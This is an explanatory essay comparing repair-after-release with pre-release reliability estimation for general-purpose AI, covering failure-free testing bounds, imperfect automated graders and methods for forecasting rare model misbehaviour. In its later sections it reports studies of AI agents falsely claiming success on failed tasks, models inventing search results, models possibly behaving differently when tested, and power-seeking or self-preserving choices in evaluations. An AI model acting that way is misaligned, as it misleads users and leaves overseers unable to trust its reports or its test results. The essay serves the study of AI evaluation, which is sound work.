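# Assuring general-purpose AI: repairing failures after release or estimating failure rates before it

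## Two ways to decide that a system is safe enough

In engineering, assurance is the work of justifying a claim that a system will not do certain harmful things, or will do them only very rarely. Engineers express "rarely" as a number, such as the example of one failure in a million demands given in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Computing has two long-established approaches to assurance. Makers of everyday software release a product that they expect to contain flaws, watch for failures, and repair them. Makers of safety-critical equipment gather evidence that dangerous failures will be rare enough before anyone depends on the equipment. Engineers and AI developers disagree about which approach suits general-purpose AI, meaning systems, chiefly large language models, that people can adapt to many tasks with little effort.

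### A browser and a flight-control computer

Google's web browser, Chrome, shows how far a company can take quick repair. In *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*, Mason and Ravichandran (2026) report that Google released a new version every four weeks from 2021, added weekly security updates in 2023, and planned a new version every two weeks from September 2026. Google does test each version first. For version 153, it was scheduled to split off the code on 17 August, offer a beta two days later, make an early stable release on 26 August and start the general release on 8 September. But those three weeks of testing don't show that the version is free of dangerous flaws, and Google expects to find more. On release day, Mason and Ravichandran (2026) wrote in *Fresher features, faster fixes* that automated AI tools and reports from the public were producing a growing volume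 of patches. They wanted to shorten the time between a repair appearing in Chrome's public code and reaching users. During that time, an attacker can read the repair, work out which flaw it closes, and attack browsers that don't yet have it. The US standards institute NIST treats this kind of upkeep as preventive maintenance, "a cost of doing business".

A flight-control computer turns a pilot's commands into movements of an aircraft's control surfaces, so its makers have to find dangerous faults before it carries passengers. They begin by listing hazards, meaning circumstances likely to lead to harm, and change the design to remove or reduce each one. This produces a set of requirements for what the computer must do. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the makers then have to show that the detailed specification satisfies the requirements, that the finished system satisfies the specification,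 and that anything else in the system can do no harm. For example, if programmers installed a whole mathematical library to get a few trigonometric functions, the makers would have to show that the rest of the library is harmless.

The makers then assemble the results into a safety case, which *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment. In the United States, they submit the case to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes how to meet the rule that a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable (on the order of one in a billion flight hours) and must never result from a single failure. Designers have to assume that any one component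 can fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, they also take planned steps to find mistakes in its requirements, design and implementation.

Both industries combine the two methods. Google tests its browser before releasing it, and airlines report incidents after their aircraft enter service. When investigators find a fault, the FAA can order a correction to every aircraft of that type, and in extreme cases it grounds the fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019–2020. But the evidence that an aircraft is safe enough must exist before it carries its first passengers, while browser users rely partly on updates that haven't been written yet.

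### Failures, faults and rates

A system fails when it does something other than what it should. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, say that a single run of a program fails if its outputs do not conform to the requirements, so a correct answer that arrives after its deadline counts as a failure. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, also count cases in which a system meets its specification but the specification described the job badly. This addition matters for chatbots because very little of their behavior is specified.

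A fault is the cause of a failure, such as a design mistake or a broken part. It can have no effect until a particular input triggers it. If a browser crashes on a malformed image because its image-reading code lacks a check, the crash is the failure and the missing check is the fault. Restarting the browser ends the failure but doesn't fix the fault.

The failure rate is how often a system does something it must not do, per request or per hour of use. It changes as programmers correct the system. In Musa and Ackerman's worked example, a system test finds 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time, and corrections made during the test reduce the estimated rate from roughly 13 failures an hour to less than one. They would also sort failures by severity, since a single rate that combines misplaced buttons with lost data is not very useful.

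A failure rate is meaningful only for a given operational profile, which describes the inputs and conditions a system meets in real use and how often each occurs. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in every thousand questions about children's medicines and never fails otherwise. On a general website where one question in a thousand concerns such medicines, its failure rate is one per million requests. On a website for new parents where one question in ten does, the same chatbot's failure rate is one per ten thousand. McDermid and colleagues make a similar point with a humanoid robot, which poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. According to a volume from the National Academies Press, a description of software use must include infrequent and exceptional cases as well as common ones.

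An incident is an event in real use in which a failure does harm or comes close to it, though not everyone uses the word this way. McDermid and colleagues discuss a Google DeepMind safety framework under which a safety case would keep the number of incidents below a prescribed level. They object that any number above zero seems highly undesirable, given the severity of the harms. On their charitable reading, an "incident" could mean that one safeguard was triggered, with several more left to prevent harm. Whether a target number of incidents is tolerable therefore depends on what counts as an incident.

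Patches and rollbacks are two common remedies for failures found after release. A patch changes the released system to remove a particular failure. A rollback replaces the released version with an earlier one. Rolling back can be faster because engineers don't need to find the fault first, but it also restores every fault the earlier version had.

### Why general-purpose AI fits neither approach neatly

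The aviation method starts from a complete specification, and none exists for everything a chatbot might write. The inputs are also open-ended. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) propose computer security as a model for managing AI risk but concede that the capabilities, uses and risks of general-purpose systems are difficult to identify in full. Developers also produce a model's behaviour by training it on examples, not by writing it line by line. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the detailed understanding on which aviation depends is currently infeasible for such systems. The browser method is also harder to apply, because there may be no faulty line of code for a patch to correct.

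### Counting the failures before a fix

Anyone who plans to repair a system after release should want to know how many failures will happen first. A simple product gives an estimate:

**failures before the fix = requests per day × failure probability per request × days until the fix works everywhere**

The last term is the exposure window, the time from a failure's first occurrence until a working fix has reached every copy in use. The simplest of Musa and Ackerman's models justifies multiplying the terms. In that model, the expected number of failures is proportional to use as long as neither the software nor its operational profile changes.

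A hypothetical chatbot that receives 10 million requests a day and fails once per million requests produces 10 failures a day. If the developer needs seven days to notice the problem, build a fix and install it everywhere, users will meet about 70 failures on average in that time. Musa and Ackerman treat failures as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that arrive at random. On that model, the count for the week would usually fall between 53 and 87.

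The estimate can be too high or too low. If the developer installs the fix gradually, so that half the traffic gets it after three days and the rest after seven, the total is 50 rather than 70. But the failure probability may also rise. Once somebody posts a prompt that gets round a chatbot's safeguards, other people copy it. The operational profile then shifts toward inputs that cause failures, and the old failure rate no longer applies.

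Even so, the product helps compare the two approaches, because each mainly reduces a different term. Google works mostly on reducing the number of days. Cutting the hypothetical window from seven days to one would reduce the expected number of failures from 70 to 10. Aviation mostly tries to lower the probability of failure. If the chatbot failed once per billion requests, the expected number of failures over the same seven days would be 0.07, or about a 7 per cent chance of seeing any failure.

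Aircraft designers do a version of this calculation for latent failures, which nothing detects or signals when they occur. A backup component, for example, can break months before anyone needs it. The FAA defines the exposure time for such a component as the period between when it is known to be working and when it will next be known to be working, so it includes any time during which the component has failed without anyone knowing. When a latent failure could contribute to a serious accident and designers cannot reasonably eliminate it, one accepted way to limit the danger is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time to no more than 1/1000. A component that fails once in 100,000 flight hours would then need a check at least every 100 flight hours.

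### What repair after release depends on

Fix-after-release assurance relies on noticing failures in use and correcting them quickly. It works only if failures are noticed, the harm done in the meantime is bearable, and the fixes work and reach every copy of the system.

Repairing a failure first requires noticing it. If nobody recognises the failure, nobody reports it or starts on a fix, and the exposure window stays open. The hypothetical chatbot would then fail 3,650 times in a year without anyone counting the failures. Such a failure is called an undetected error. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, as an example of how hard it can be to demonstrate conclusively that software has failed. The Post Office prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls in accounts that the software had got wrong. People saw the wrong numbers but blamed the managers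 for them.

The product also gives only the number of failures, not their severity. Seventy wrong drug doses could injure 70 people, while 70 rude replies would only be embarrassing. Faster repair also cannot prevent the first failure if the developer learns of a problem only when it occurs. If one occurrence is too many, shortening the exposure window from a week to an hour does not make the approach acceptable.

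Suppose the chatbot's developer issues a patch that prevents nine out of ten of the bad answers. One failure a day remains, so the exposure window has not closed, even if the developer has announced that it has. An imperfect repair can still be well worth making. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves an aircraft fleet's long-run safety, even if some repairs are faulty and the fleet keeps flying meanwhile. Distributing a fix also takes time, and users are not protected until their own copy has it. Google offers organisations that need more time to manage updates a version of Chrome on an eight-week cycle, and its Chromebook laptops receive new releases only after separate testing.

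People disagree about whether general-purpose AI meets these conditions. OpenAI and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, among others, favour learning from use and correcting problems as they appear. Critics reply that some failures of advanced AI would leave no chance to correct them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept "learning by doing" where the harm from failure is tolerable, but not where the risks are existential or irreversible.

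## What failure-free testing can prove, and how much of it is needed

If even one failure would be unacceptable, a developer needs evidence of reliability before release. The most direct way to get it is to run the system on inputs like those it will receive in use and count the failures. If there are none, the developer can put an upper limit on how often the system is likely to fail, but can't conclude that it never will. Lowering that limit takes a great many tests.

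### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every test, and the result of one test has no bearing on the next. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails often is unlikely to manage a long clean run. To turn this into a bound, find the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

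**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure probability were higher, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. So n clean tests support a failure probability of at most about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to estimate the maximum risk of complications that no patient in a study has suffered. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

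For the hypothetical chatbot with 10 million requests a day, the bound works out as follows.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure probability supported | Failures per day at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.01, or one every 100 days |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A flawless chatbot would pass a million tests, but one that fails once in ten million requests would also pass them all about 90 per cent of the time, so the result barely distinguishes the two. Higher confidence requires more tests, as does a lower bound. Littlewood (2000) calculates in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that 99 per cent confidence in a failure probability no higher than one in a thousand takes about 4,600 failure-free tests, and one in ten thousand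 takes about 46,000.

AI developers already run tests of this kind, on a smaller scale. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers, the upper bound on its harm rate for such prompts is 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. A model that gave a harmful answer to one such prompt in a thousand would still have a 59 per cent chance of a perfect score. Kaur still finds benchmarks useful for detecting more common harms. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred, requiring 299 clean results is enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing it below 5 per cent.

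The derivation assumes that the failure probability stays constant, the tests are independent, they have the same mix of inputs as real use, and somebody recognises every failure. According to Littlewood, engineers who test flight-control computers can simulate real operation fairly accurately. Their main difficulty is the number of hours of testing needed.

### A million years on the test bench

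For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of number of tests. Supporting a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a similar requirement of no more than one failure in a billion 10-hour missions. At that rate, the mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one unit would wait more than 1.1 million years on average to see a single failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such equipment rarely allows more than ten.

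Even those figures are optimistic, because one observed failure gives a very poor estimate of a rate. Under the 3/n rule, supporting the requirement would take a failure-free run three times as long, or about 342 years with 10,000 units.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines whether prior knowledge of a system can reduce the testing it needs. It uses Bayesian statistics, which revise a prior belief in light of new evidence. If an observer starts with no useful knowledge and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of the system surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours must first watch a billion hours without a failure. A strong prior belief shortens the test, but the conclusion then rests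 mostly on that belief. In the paper's example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of surviving a million hours must believe in roughly the million-hour figure before the test begins.

### Why finding and fixing faults does not close the gap

Testers usually run a program until it fails, repair the fault, and continue testing. The failure rate falls as they repeat this. Statistical models of reliability growth extrapolate the trend, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that the predictions are often accurate for modest reliability targets. If the trend continued far enough, a developer might be able to claim ultra-high reliability without centuries of testing.

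Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. For one program, A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. They fitted a line in which each repair cuts the probability to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs a second, their requirement of one failure in a billion missions comes to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and at the same input rate, testers would need about 340,000 years on average to find that bug alone. The figures for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

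These numbers assume that a trend fitted to six repairs would hold perfectly for the next 17, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. They are large for a more general reason. Testers find a fault by running into it, so a fault that causes one failure in N inputs takes about N inputs to find. The last fault that programmers must remove causes failures almost as rarely as the requirement permits (in A1, at about three times the permitted rate). Finding it therefore takes nearly as long as testing the finished program.

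Records from real projects also show diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run the program for 6,380 seconds, and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. By the 130th, they had run it for 74,364 seconds, and the estimate was 1,054 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so those that remain are harder to find and contribute less to the failure rate.

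A 1984 study by E. N. Adams shows how rarely a fault left in software may cause a failure. Adams sorted the faults in nine IBM software products by how long each would take, on average, to cause a failure. In the table that Littlewood reproduces, about a third of the faults in every product would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. The most active faults, which would each cause a failure every 19 months or so, made up at most about 1 per cent of the total. Removing one of the least active faults makes almost no difference to the failure rate, but a program with 1,000 of them would fail about once every five years on each machine.

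A repair can also make a program worse. Most growth models assume perfect repairs or average out the bad ones, but Littlewood and Strigini object that for safety-critical software the possible damage from one bad repair has no upper limit. Earlier failures give no information about a fault that the latest repair introduced. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last change. The tester must then rely on the 3/n bound again, with n starting from zero.

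### What remains when testing cannot show enough

Littlewood and Strigini do not think the extreme requirements are absurd. At a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and the system is likely to be one of many critical systems on board. They argue that engineers might build a system this reliable but not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time.

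Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which describes the choices this leaves. A system can go into service with only limited confidence that it meets its requirement, or it can stay out of service. Alternatively, those responsible can set a weaker requirement, at least early in the system's working life, and openly defend it as a social and political judgment about acceptable risk. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this last option to claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

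Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, ended up with something close to the weaker requirement. Its main protection software was originally supposed to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000. A re-examination of the whole plant's safety case then found that one in 1,000 was good enough. The plant also had a much simpler, hard-wired backup, so its safety did not depend on the software alone.

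Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect consider probabilities of design faults impossible to establish and think that trying invites self-delusion. Others have cited the pair's own argument to defend certification without numbers, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, regulators were right not to ask for it. Littlewood and Strigini reply that comparing rival certification methods requires asking which makes accidents rarer, and that this is a question about probabilities. They also deny having set a universal limit, such as one in 10,000, on what can be demonstrated. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can feasibly collect.

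### Cheap tests and imperfect graders

Testing a language model is much quicker than testing a flight-control computer. A ten-hour flight takes ten hours to test, while a chatbot can answer a request in seconds and its developer can run many copies at once. If each answer takes ten seconds, 10,000 copies could complete three billion tests in about five weeks. Current evaluations are much smaller. The largest of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as a ceiling on what is feasible. Still, the number of tests need not be the main obstacle for any but the rarest failures.

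Butler and Finelli noted that ultra-high reliability can be measured if a system needs few inputs in real use and engineers can test it much faster than real time. They added that someone must also determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that, with cheaper computing, the doubt was now about whether to trust the test equipment and the oracle, which is whatever decides if an output is correct. A chatbot's oracle is the person or program that grades its answers. If people spent one minute on each of three billion answers, they would need about 25,000 working years. Developers therefore use another language model for much of the grading, and that model makes mistakes.

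Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the relation between what a grader reports and what is true:

**share of answers flagged = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × true failure rate**

A grader's detection rate, d, is the proportion of real failures it flags. If a grader that raises no false alarms flags nothing in n tests, the 3/n bound applies to d × p, where p is the true failure probability, so p can be as high as 3/(d × n). A grader that misses half the failures therefore doubles the bound on p. A million tests with no flagged failures then support a bound of 6 failures in a million instead of 3, and a claim of one in a billion needs six billion tests instead of three billion.

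That would be tolerable if the grader missed failures at random, but it might catch every crude error in a medical answer and miss every plausible but wrong dose. Then d is zero for wrong doses, and no number of tests can bound how often they occur. The chatbot could give a wrong dose in 1 per cent of its answers, or 10,000 times in a million tests, and the report would still show a million passes. More testing with the same grader would lower the calculated ceiling on the failure rate and increase misplaced confidence in the chatbot.

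A grader that accepts the system's own account of its work can miss about half the failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs by AI agents (systems that act through tools) on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The agents claimed success in 45 per cent of the failures on airline tasks and 48 per cent on retail tasks. Anyone relying on those claims would have to raise the ceiling on the failure rate from 3 in a million to nearly 6. The share ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for a Qwen model, so a developer can't assume that a grader's detection rate on one model holds for the next. In the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, the agents falsely claimed success in only 3 per cent of failures. According to the paper, other differences between the tasks may explain some of this gap.

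A strong model used as a checker can consistently miss a particular kind of error. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 judged problems about beams, some of which slightly exceeded a mechanical limit. It rejected all six problems that exceeded the limit by 0.1 per cent and none of the six that exceeded it by 0.03 per cent. It also accepted all 30 valid beams in that set, so a check that used only the valid beams and the larger violations would have found no errors in its grading. Six cases is a small sample, and the problems did not state that their numbers were exact, so the model may have been allowing for rounding. The reason makes no difference to the bound on the failure rate, because if violations that small count as failures, this grader would have passed them all.

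False alarms cause a different problem. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand will produce about 1,000 flags in a million tests, even if the chatbot never fails. Staff can check those by hand. Feng and colleagues instead correct for the grader's errors statistically. The tester estimates both error rates from a small sample labelled by people, then makes the pass mark stricter to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. In one example, they use 100 human labels and 10,000 machine-graded answers to test for a failure rate below 25 per cent. The method can't test for a failure rate as low as one in a million. Even with 10,000 good answers labelled by hand, the estimate of a one-in-a-thousand false-alarm rate would have a standard error of about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the failure rate being tested. The detection rate is even harder to estimate, because that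 requires examples of real failures, which are rare.

### Tests that do not resemble use

Chatbots and agents usually fail some of their tests, so developers seldom get a failure-free run. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) ask instead how likely the next session is to produce a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. The developer repairs or plans for each kind of failure as it appears, and an algorithm updates an upper limit on the probability of meeting a new one. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it, whereas an ordinary confidence bound loses its guarantee if the developer keeps checking and stops at a convenient moment. Li and colleagues tested the method on records of real coding sessions and got tighter limits than an older estimator for the same problem. But the limit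 does not cover a known failure that comes back because its repair didn't work.

The basic method also assumes a fixed mix of tasks that is the same in testing and in use. Li and colleagues extend it to tests drawn from a different mix when the developer knows how the two differ. Without that knowledge, the 3/n bound can be wrong by a large factor. In the earlier chatbot example, questions about children's medicines are 100 times more common on a website for new parents than on a general one. If the developer tests a million requests from the general site and sees no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate there is 3 in a million. On the parents' site the bound could be 300 in a million, because every failure in the general traffic might concern children's medicines.

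It is worse if the tests leave something out altogether. Let u be the share of real requests that resemble nothing in the tests. The chatbot might fail on all of them, so the most that the developer can claim is:

**failure probability ≤ 3/n + u**

If u is one in a thousand, a million failure-free tests support a ceiling of about 1,003 failures in a million. Three billion tests would lower it only to about 1,000. Kaur makes the same point more generally, that without an assumption linking the test inputs to real ones, a perfect score puts no limit on failures in use. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By one measure, the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large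 public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

Attackers undermine the bound more directly, because they don't draw their requests at random. Suppose one prompt in ten billion gets a dangerous answer. Three billion random tests would probably miss every such prompt, but an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly. Testers also find it hard to imitate attackers while keeping the tests independent. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has carried out one trial, not a hundred.

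Ordinary test sets have a milder form of this problem, since their writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. If a model handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely, so the extra versions add little information. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics as a rough approximation. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 0.3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

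The way a model is used also changes after release, as people bring it new tasks or the developer connects it to new tools. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment by testing it in another. A language model might also detect a test and behave differently during it, so even testing on a perfect copy of real traffic could give the wrong reliability estimate. Forecasting methods for particular models are meant to get more information from limited tests, but they also require assumptions about future use.

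### Evidence other than testing

Aviation certification has never rested on testing alone. DO-178B, the guidelines for airborne software that Littlewood discusses, sets no numerical failure rate, on the grounds that the available methods could not give enough confidence in one. It recommends careful development practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini's unkind summary in 1993 was that regulators require a very low failure probability and, since nobody can prove it, accept some other, insufficient method. Even so, Littlewood grants that the service records of recent airliners have borne out the claims made before they flew. But he also mentions the Ariane 5 rocket disaster, which happened even though the engineers were no less competent.

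A development method's past success is only limited evidence that the next product will be reliable. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten products, all of which met their reliability requirement. For someone who knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes, which is 11/12, or 92 per cent, after ten. This falls far short of near-certainty. It also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and they know of no convincing way to measure that similarity. Evidence about design helps when engineers make small changes to a proven product and keep its parts simple and separate, because they can then follow the effect of each change.

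Formal proof can establish more than testing because engineers prove that the program satisfies a mathematical specification for every possible input. The proof may contain a mistake, and the specification may not describe what people need, so Littlewood treats a proof as grounds for assigning a probability that the program has no faults. In his example, a complex main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and a simple backup has a 99 per cent chance of being fault-free. If the presence of a fault in the backup is statistically independent of failures in the main system, the pair fails on at most one demand in a million. Testing that claim directly, at 99 per cent confidence, would take about 4.6 million demands without a failure. The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, but Littlewood considers independence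 more plausible when it concerns whether the backup has any faults at all.

Most of this evidence is not yet available for learned models, partly because they lack a complete specification, which is hard to write even for a narrow task. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives the example "detect a pedestrian in the road", which leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, how far away or how hidden the person may be, and how many misses in a row are tolerable. Established software methods still apply to the computers and programs that run the model, but they are poorly suited to finding what the model failed to learn.

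Some properties of learned models can be proved, but only on a limited scale. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes solvers that check whether any small change to a given input would alter a classifier's decision. These solvers don't scale well to large models or inputs with many dimensions, and a proof about inputs close to a single example covers far less than everything a user might type. Process evidence is also limited, since Dong and colleagues find that validated standards are lacking. It is also hard to make only a small change to a proven design when retraining can affect a model's behaviour on many tasks at once.

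Dong and colleagues try to make up some of the difference by combining an operational profile with estimates of how often a classifier errs on slight variations of its inputs. They tested this on underwater and ground vehicles, whose inputs are much easier to describe than a chatbot's. Burton expects that developers of many applications won't be able to make a convincing safety argument unless they restrict what they require of the model, for example by narrowing the situations in which it operates.

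## Forecasting how often a language model will fail

A developer who records only passes and failures learns little when every test passes. With a language model, the developer can also measure how close each passed test came to failing, and usually has records of what people asked the previous model. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have used this evidence to forecast failures before release. Anthropic's method extrapolates from a small set of test queries to a much larger one. OpenAI's method runs past conversations through the unreleased model.

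### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the next attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer will show a particular behaviour. An ordinary test draws one answer per query, so it would probably record a pass both for a query that elicits the behaviour once in a thousand attempts and for one that does so once in a million. A tester can tell the two apart by drawing thousands of answers, or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

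Much of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually contain worse ones. To estimate how much worse, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

**score = −ln(−ln p)**

The score rises as p rises. They then assume that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random values. If so, the proportion of queries above a given score follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

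**ln(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b**

They find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, they set the share to 1 in 100,000, solve for the score, and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. The corresponding scores are −2.22 and −1.93, so the top score rises by 0.29 when the number of queries grows tenfold. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 queries, would bring it to −1.36, a probability of about 0.02. The worst query would then succeed about once in 50 attempts, compared with about once in 1,000 in the test.

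The same line can be used to estimate how many queries exceed a given danger level, and the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment will show the behaviour. That chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

### How well the extrapolation worked

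Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for harmful information about 19 topics in chemistry and biology. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts of the worst query's elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were that close.

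A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, including those of harmless queries, underestimated the worst query 72 per cent of the time. The straight-line method did so 34 per cent of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the straight-line method leans towards caution. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

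Errors in the worst-query forecasts averaged 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by a factor of hundreds or more. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error in absolute terms was below 0.02.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute. A real attacker would accept any wording that contained the information, so they also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 queries and at least 100 sampled answers to each, and searched the answers for a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving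 options in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the bell curve. However, a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do with real tools.

This evidence is better than Butler and Finelli had for extending a trend from six repairs to 23, because Jones and colleagues could check the extrapolated part of their line. But they checked it over at most three powers of ten. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six, although they suggest that forecasting for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The line also still depends on ten points. A different sample of queries could change its slope, and the sample might contain none of the queries that matter most at the larger scale.

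The method also requires someone to name the behaviour in advance and to draw the test queries from the same mix as the real ones. Jones and colleagues studied what happens when the number of queries grows, not when their content changes. Unlike real attackers, their simulated attackers did not adjust their queries in response to the model's answers.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI starts with the conversations themselves. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

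1. The developer takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, settles on a grading procedure for each kind, and counts how often each one occurs. The resulting rates are the forecast.
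5. After release, the developer applies the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

The method, called deployment simulation, replays only one reply per conversation, so it may miss problems that develop as the user and the new model respond to each other. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

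They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as hateful material or help with violent crime. Others were misleading conduct, such as inventing web search results or claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done. Another language model did the grading, so every rate below reflects what that grader flagged. A failure it consistently missed would be missing from both the forecast and the later check.

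The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test because the researchers fixed them before looking at the results. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first inspected the production data. For the earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

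### How close the forecasts came

Before deciding whether to release a model, a developer may want to know whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test that uses real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Among forbidden-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 92 per cent of cases and Challenging Prompts in 54 per cent.

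Those percentages represent 12 and 7 out of only 13 cases. In three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts got wrong, it gave no direction because neither the old model nor the new one produced any extremist content in the test. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of the larger changes.

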